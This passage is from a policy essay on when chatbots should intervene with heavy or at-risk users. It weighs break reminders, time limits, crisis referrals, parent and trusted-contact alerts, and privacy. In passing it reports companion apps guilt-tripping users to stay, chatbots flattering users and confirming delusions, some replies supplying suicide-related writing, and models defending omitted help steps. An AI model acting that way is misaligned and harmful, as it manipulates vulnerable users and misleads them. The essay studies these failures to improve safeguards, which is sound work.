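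We can't tell from their complaints how often this happened, since people who got a useful warning had less reason to post about it. But the complaints illustrate what can go wrong when a chatbot starts looking for signs of illness because a conversation is long, since most long conversations are harmless. The instruction to avoid flattery doesn't have this problem, because neither a novelist nor a person with delusions needs flattery. There is also no obvious reason to limit that instruction to long conversations.

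### Pop-ups in online casinos

Gambling researchers have tested reminders on real customers during long sessions. In *Is "Pop-up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?*, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the casino introduced the message with 400,000 from afterwards.

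In each period, a little over 4,000 sessions reached 1,000 games. Five of them ended at that point before the message existed, and 45 did afterwards. The message made people nine times as likely to stop, but only about 1% of those who saw it did so.

Auer and Griffiths then tested an improved message in *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-up* (2015). It told players that hardly anyone plays more than 1,000 games and mentioned common false beliefs about winning. The share who stopped rose from 0.67% to 1.39%. Wording matters, but only one more person stopped for every 140 who saw the message.

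Neither study randomly assigned players to see the messages, so other changes between the periods could have affected the results. Whether players stopped immediately is also a narrow measure of success, since the messages may have led some to stop ten minutes later or play less the next day.

Other experiments have had more encouraging results. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies and found average effects of about 0.4 standard deviations on what gamblers thought and 0.5 on what they did. These effects are moderate, but far larger than the casino results suggest. One likely reason is that experiments often take place in laboratories, where people play briefly, know they are being watched and have little of their own money at stake. The casino data are more relevant to someone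 using a chatbot alone late at night.

It isn't clear whether chatbot users would respond more or less than gamblers. They might respond more, because a conversation has more natural stopping points than a slot machine, which offers another game within seconds, and because players who reach 1,000 games are unusually persistent. But some chatbots pressure users to stay. De Freitas and two colleagues found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that popular companion apps answered more than a third of farewells with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving.

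A reminder could get someone to say goodbye, only for the chatbot to talk them out of leaving. China's rules also require providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid them from prolonging the interaction to keep the user there. This may matter more than the two-hour notice because it helps people who have already decided to stop.

### Limits on phones, apps and games

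A time limit can be a suggestion, a setting that people choose for themselves, or a block that they can't easily remove. The less restrictive kinds have had small effects. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents that NPR described in 2024, average use in TikTok's tests fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a reduction of just over 1%.

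Limits that people set for themselves did better in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Over twelve weeks, participants who could set daily limits for their apps used social media and other tempting apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day. Because they chose their own limits, the result may not apply to people who don't want limits.

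Stricter limits can affect mood as well as time spent. In *No More FOMO*, Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018) asked 143 students either to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day or to carry on as usual. After three weeks, the group with limits was less lonely, and its members who started out more depressed had improved more than similar students in the other group. Anxiety, self-esteem and general well-being did not differ significantly. Students knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced the results.

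The benefit looks smaller across many such experiments. In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024), Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe that social media harms teenagers, objected that he had combined breaks of a day with breaks of several weeks, and that the longer ones did help. This is reasonable, because a day without Instagram may feel more like withdrawal than relief. Their objection also makes a short break after three hours look less promising.

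Here are the results side by side:

| Intervention | Effect on behaviour | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Casino pop-up, 2014 | about 1% stop at once | not measured |
| Improved casino pop-up, 2015 | 1.4% stop at once | not measured |
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | 1.5 minutes a day less | – |
| Self-chosen app limits | 22 minutes a day less (16%) | – |
| Ten minutes per platform | kept to a low limit | less lonely, no clear change in general well-being |
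| Experiments with less social media, pooled | varied | about 0.09 standard deviations, not significant |
| Two weeks without AI | nearly complete stop | 0.10 standard deviations less lonely |

Even a legal limit may not reduce heavy use. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined billions of hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible sign that heavy gaming had become less common (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). The data did not show players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall in heavy gaming among minors. Minors could also have avoided the limit by borrowing an adult's account or switching to a game that enforced it less strictly. A teenager could get around a chatbot's time limit in the same ways.

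### How large an effect should we expect?

Suppose that break reminders reduced chatbot use by 16%, as much as the self-chosen limits did for apps. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, stopping almost completely for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. If the benefit is proportional to the reduction in use, reminders would reduce loneliness by

0.16 × 0.10 = 0.016 standard deviations.

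Nobody would notice a change that small in themselves. A trial would need about 61,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than the trials in this field have.

The assumption of proportionality could be wrong in either direction. If the harm comes from the hours after midnight and not the first hours of a session, a reminder that prevents only the late hours could help much more than the assumption implies. If displacement comes mostly from short questions, a reminder after three hours would have no effect because those questions would never trigger it.

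A provider with hundreds of millions of users could test whether break reminders work. Where the law requires a notice at least every three hours, the provider can't have a control group that gets no notice, but it can show the notice more often. It could randomly assign users to get a notice after one, two or three hours, and to see different wordings. It could then compare how many stopped, how many returned within ten minutes, how often they chatted through the night, and how they answered a short questionnaire a month later. SB 243 won't produce this information by itself, because the annual reports that companies must send to California's Office of Suicide Prevention cover crisis referrals, not what people did after a break reminder.

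### Could the reminder itself hurt?

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that such reminders could cause harm. Most people who talk to a companion chatbot already know it isn't human, so they learn nothing new from the notice. For someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them, it may be a painful reminder that no person does. The notice is also likely to appear at a bad moment, since a person who has been talking to a companion for three hours may be having a difficult night.

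The Florida case supports the first part of this argument. According to the New York Times article that the California committee quotes, a line above all of Setzer's chats stated that everything the characters said was made up. He knew the character wasn't a real person and became attached to it anyway. But a permanent notice is easy to ignore, and a pop-up might have got more attention.

One reply is that some users do lose track of what they are talking to, as the Belgian man apparently did, and need to be told. People also have a right not to be deceived about this, even if the truth is unwelcome. The possible harm is also hypothetical so far, since nobody has shown that these notices make lonely people feel either worse or better.

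I would separate the two messages. A suggestion to take a break doesn't have to mention that the chatbot isn't human, and the company can disclose that clearly at the start, when the user is less likely to be upset. California combines both in one notice to minors. China keeps them apart for ordinary users, who get only a reminder about their time after two hours. But it requires the message about AI-generated content for users who seem dependent, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most. These users may also need that message most, so I would test both wordings on them before choosing one.

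### Cheap, uniform and enforceable

The lawmakers' best argument is that a reminder is so small a burden that it would be worth having even if it helped very few people. Suppose a company shows a million notices, each takes five seconds to read, and 1% of users stop, as in the casino. The notices would take about 1,400 hours of attention in total and end 10,000 sessions, or a little over eight minutes of attention for each session ended. If even a small share of those sessions were harmful, the reminders would be worthwhile. The timer's many false alarms also matter much less if a wrongly reminded user loses only five seconds.

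Break reminders are also the same for every user, so the company doesn't have to decide who is lonely or deluded. Complying with the crisis protocols in the same laws is harder, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that it may require companies to monitor conversations and store sensitive information.

A regulator can also check compliance with a test account and a clock. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. TechNet complained that this exposes companies to lawsuits over a glitch that delays a single notice, but the complaint also shows how clear the duty is. Proving in court that a chatbot had been too agreeable would be much harder.

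Reminders were also politically feasible. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill on companion chatbots for minors because he thought it might amount to a total ban. A year later, the state Senate passed its version of SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Reminders may have made it easier to agree on stronger rules.

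These are good arguments for a reminder, but they don't carry over to a hard limit. Cutting somebody off is much more disruptive than a five-second interruption, particularly if they are in distress and have nobody else to talk to that night. Easy enforcement also has a drawback, because a company can prove that it showed every notice on time even while its chatbot confirms a user's delusion that his neighbours are spying on him.

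## When should a chatbot intervene?

A chatbot should intervene when the expected benefit to people at risk is greater than the expected burden on everyone else who triggers the same warning sign. This depends on the response as well as the signal, so a weak signal can justify showing a notice that takes five seconds to read but not calling the user's mother.

### Weighing help against false alarms

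Suppose an alarm goes off for a user who is at risk with probability p. Let B be the benefit of acting if they are at risk, and C the cost of acting if they aren't. On average, acting brings a benefit of p × B and a cost of (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C).

If helping one person does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the company should intervene whenever p, the probability that the user needs help, is above 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%.

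The alarms in the earlier example of a million users give very different values of p:

| Alarm | Probability that a flagged user is heavily attached | B must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by time | 0.6% | 166 × C |
| Content detector | 10.7% | 8 × C |
| Both alarms, if their errors are unrelated | 33% | 2 × C |

Whether the time alarm justifies even a mild notice is a close call. Suppose the notice takes five seconds to read and 1% of the people at risk stop because of it, as in the casino. To justify the notice, each stop would have to be worth at least 166 × 5 ÷ 0.01 seconds of other people's time, or about 23 hours. Preventing a breakdown is worth far more than that, but an ordinary early night is worth less.

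Contacting relatives based on time alone is much harder to defend. For every heavily attached user whose family the company contacted, it would also worry the families of 166 users who aren't heavily attached.

B and C are hard to compare because nobody knows how many embarrassing phone calls equal one person helped. B is much larger for a suicide plan than for attachment, so a company should respond to a possible suicide plan at a much lower probability. B also includes the chance that the response works, so a useless response isn't justified even when the danger is nearly certain. OpenAI acknowledges it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it doesn't say how many.

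### Four signals side by side

| | Time | Content trajectory | Affect markers | Dependency signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | how long and how often someone chats | where the themes are heading and whether the chatbot keeps agreeing | loneliness, despair or elation | failed attempts to stop, distress at endings, no other confidant |
| How early | after hours, or days if use is rising | after a few dozen messages | at the first emotional message | usually after weeks |
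| How it fails | flags programmers, misses short crises | mistakes fiction for belief, loses track in new chats | flags ordinary sadness, misses happy delusions | flags enthusiasts, misses what users don't mention |
| Privacy cost | low | high, because software reads the messages and keeps a score | high, but small if software already reads the content | high, because it takes months of history |
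| Evidence | many studies, weak links with harm | labels good for suicidal thoughts, much weaker for delusions | real differences between groups, little for individuals | tracks problems better than time, mostly in single surveys |

None of the four is reliable enough to justify drastic action by itself. But the company doesn't need a trend to confirm an explicit statement of danger, such as a user writing that they plan to kill themselves tonight.

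### A graded scheme

One way to combine the signals is to use milder responses for signals that are wrong more often. The scheme below combines existing findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| What the company observes | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Long use, nothing else | a light notice at most | a few seconds |
| Long or rising use, and worsening content | the chatbot answers more carefully | a less agreeable conversation |
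| Explicit danger, at any length | crisis help in the next reply | an unneeded phone number |
| Serious danger that a trained reviewer confirms | an alert to someone the user has chosen | embarrassment and lost trust |

Answering more carefully means no longer building on the user's theory, saying what is wrong with it, and encouraging the user to talk to other people. It doesn't mean looking for signs of illness in everyone who has a long conversation, which Claude's users complained about.

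The time someone spends with a chatbot helps in deciding when to intervene, because early warning signs in the conversation are unreliable and a real problem is more likely if the person's hours have also risen sharply. But once the content is bad enough, the chatbot should change course however long the person has spent on it.

Suppose the man who gradually comes to believe that he has discovered a new force has his 80-message conversation between 8:00 p.m. and midnight, and that two weeks ago he chatted for only twenty minutes a day. By 10:30 his running score has risen by three points. Because his hours have risen too, the chatbot stops praising the theory and suggests showing it to a physicist. At 11:00 he gets the ordinary three-hour notice. If his score still passes 5 at 11:30, the company moves the conversation to its most careful model, regardless of session length. That model asks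 how he has been sleeping and whether he has told anyone about his discovery.

The programmer with the coding agent gets a notice after three hours and another after six. The chatbot does nothing else, because her messages are about code. That evening she opens a new chat and writes in her first message that she plans to kill herself tonight. The chatbot gives her crisis help in its first reply, although the session is a minute old and her earlier chats showed no trend.

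A company could test the more careful answers by giving them to a random half of the users who qualify, then comparing how the two groups sleep, what they believe and how many complain. It couldn't ethically withhold crisis help from a control group, but it could compare offering a phone number with offering a button that connects the person to a counsellor.

### What companies do once a signal goes off

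The least intrusive intervention is to switch the model that answers. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimated that 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of its policies than before, but this figure covers a whole model update, so we can't tell how much the switching contributed.

Safety summaries, the short notes that ChatGPT keeps about earlier warning signs, also change its replies. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which suggests that false alarms do little harm at this level of intervention. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake about someone's state of mind could affect their chats until the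 note expires.

When danger is explicit, the usual response is to refer the user to a crisis line. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in TIME, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The article was probably based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Scale AI published the same month. *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and specified what a good reply should contain.

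Even when a model met every criterion for recognizing a crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help, such as naming a specific crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations. The rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

The researchers examined 200 of the incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to a human being, although 18% offered none in the final reply. Incomplete conversations made up 35.3% of recognized crises, so the chatbot never pointed to anyone in only about 2% of recognized crises (5.5% of 35.3%).

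Chatbots may also be worse at spotting distress than the TIME article suggests. When 25 models were tested three times each on 713 conversations, they fully recognized the crisis in 68% of cases (36,337 of about 53,500). Some of the other replies may have shown recognition without naming the distress, and the clinicians disagreed about whether that should count.

Replies hardly improved as the danger grew. Models met about 70% of the criteria when the user was planning harm and 72% when the user was already acting on the plan. One model's safety filter returned an empty reply in only 0.8% of the conversations about planning suicide but in 34.2% of those with an escalating pattern, where it would have left an agitated person without a response.

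However, Rein and colleagues also found that longer replies scored higher, and the top-scoring model's typical reply was 747 words long. The benchmark may therefore partly reward thoroughness that makes replies too long for someone in crisis to use.

Giving a crisis line's number does not make the rest of a reply safe. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations that the nonprofit Transluce simulated. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but some replies suggested support while also supplying suicide-related writing or helping the user prepare for death.

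Chatbot safeguards also have gaps. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic found leading chatbots struggle when risks are subtle or unfold slowly. Companies have failed to extend their suicide safeguards to most other conditions, including bipolar disorder and eating disorders, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

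Even a correct referral may achieve nothing. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her best friend and her therapist but shared them with ChatGPT over many months. ChatGPT recommended the American crisis line 988, but it is unclear whether she called. She died by suicide in February 2025. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, argues that people who intend to kill themselves need to be connected to a trained human. A button that calls the crisis line would come closer to providing that connection than a phone number in the chatbot's reply.

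### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

OpenAI alerts parents when it detects a serious risk in chats on a teenager's linked account, and Meta announced similar alerts in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*). In theory, an alert can bring help even when the teenager doesn't call a hotline.

OpenAI's alerts mostly failed to arrive in one set of tests. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes testers posing as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, and explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. One alert, sent before the teen mode launched in August 2026, came three days after the first disclosure. The testers concluded that alerts depend on an account's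 history rather than on how serious a message is.

If so, the system works backwards. History helps in interpreting ambiguous messages, but a teenager's request for a suicide plan needs little interpretation. Some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take several hours because it must check the parent's identity. It said it aims to send alerts within an hour after that. The checks are reasonable, since an alert to the wrong adult could be dangerous. But some of the test accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and Common Sense Media stood by its findings.

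The failure rate is uncertain because there were so few accounts. If 13 accounts could have received alerts and none did, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 21%. If only six had been linked long enough, it could be as high as 39%. Even at that rate, most parents would not be alerted. The headline about two alerts in 450 prompts is less informative, because all the prompts came from one account and a single alert can cover many messages.

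Referrals in the chats were also unreliable. ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that psychiatrists had judged necessary. An earlier study found a similar rate for general chatbots, and companion chatbots did worse, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate one person to be alerted, who has to accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained staff then review the situation, ideally in under an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short message without any chat details.

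A false alarm does less harm when the user has chosen the contact in advance, because the user has agreed to the alert and picked someone likely to react well. The human review should also raise p. But the people in most danger may have no one to nominate, or may never open the settings. OpenAI's announcement also gives no evidence that the alerts prevent harm.

Reviewers can also alert the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic reportedly passed on a Claude conversation where a woman allegedly threatened to shoot up a Florida sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. Anthropic had not confirmed the case, according to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two such reports in six weeks and complains that Anthropic has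 published no threshold for them. Both concerned alleged threats to others, but a lonely user who reads about them may not realize that their own situation is different.

### Privacy and paternalism

Rottenberg's death is a strong reason to monitor conversations. No relative or doctor could respond to what she had told only ChatGPT, so a strict privacy rule would have protected her secret but removed her last chance of help.

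The opposing argument is that people confide in chatbots because nobody else is listening. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the users who write about suicide, and news of an arrest leads a quarter of them to stop writing about it. The detector then finds only 60% of the original group, and the people who stopped writing don't get a crisis number. C doesn't include this harm, because it falls on people at risk whom the detector never flags.

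A reasonable compromise is to reserve human review for serious danger and tell users beforehand when it can happen. OpenAI promises on its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, that no conversation will go to reviewers under this feature unless the user is notified first. That is fair to the user, but it also gives someone who doesn't want help a chance to take back what they wrote.

An intervention can respect someone's privacy and still be paternalistic if it overrides their wishes. People who have repeatedly tried to stop may welcome a limit, and people in a delusional spiral can't easily tell that the chatbot is misleading them. But many adults enjoy long conversations with a companion chatbot and have good reasons for preferring it to the human company available to them. Treating them as patients is insulting and may drive them to an app with no safeguards.

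Contacting a relative can harm even someone who really is in danger. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father and warns ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. In a case like hers, B could be negative, and then no probability would be high enough to justify the alert. Teenagers should be able to name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and reviewers should check the conversation for signs of abuse before they alert a parent.

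Changing the chatbot for everyone would avoid part of this dispute. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that simulated empathy and excessive validation encourage dependence and reinforce delusions, and that chatbots should support human relationships instead of replacing them. If a chatbot flattered nobody, the company wouldn't need an alarm to identify which users it should stop flattering. But people who benefit from a warm companion would lose some of that warmth, and the chatbot would still need a way to respond to suicidal users.

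### Liability and the threshold

OpenAI, Google and other companies face lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with their chatbots. Supporters of liability can argue that without it, a company has too little reason to care about the cases its chatbot misses, because the families suffer the harm while the company keeps the revenue. Critics can reply that liability encourages companies to protect themselves instead of their users. For example, a chatbot that answers every sad message with a hotline number may look responsible in court, even if users learn to ignore the number.

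Liability could also discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that detected a suicide plan and did nothing may look worse to a jury than one that never checked. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking whether a company used reasonable detection methods, so that it could not escape liability simply by not knowing.

There are good arguments for letting companies, regulators or clinicians set the threshold. Companies know how often their alarms are wrong and can adjust them when a model changes, but they also profit from longer conversations. Regulators answer to the public, but their three-hour rule became law without much evidence. Clinicians know what helps people in a crisis, but they don't always agree. Leaving the decision to the model would not settle the matter either. When Rein and colleagues asked models to compare their own replies with replies that included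 a missing step towards help, 39.4% of the explanations explicitly defended the omission.

The decision rule suggests a way to divide the work among companies, regulators and users. The probability p is a fact that companies should measure for every alarm and publish together with the share of cases they miss. How many false alarms are acceptable for each person helped is a value judgement, which regulators should make in public with advice from clinicians and people who have been through such a crisis. Where a response mainly affects the user, adults could adjust the threshold themselves, for example by asking ChatGPT to alert a sister sooner than it normally would.
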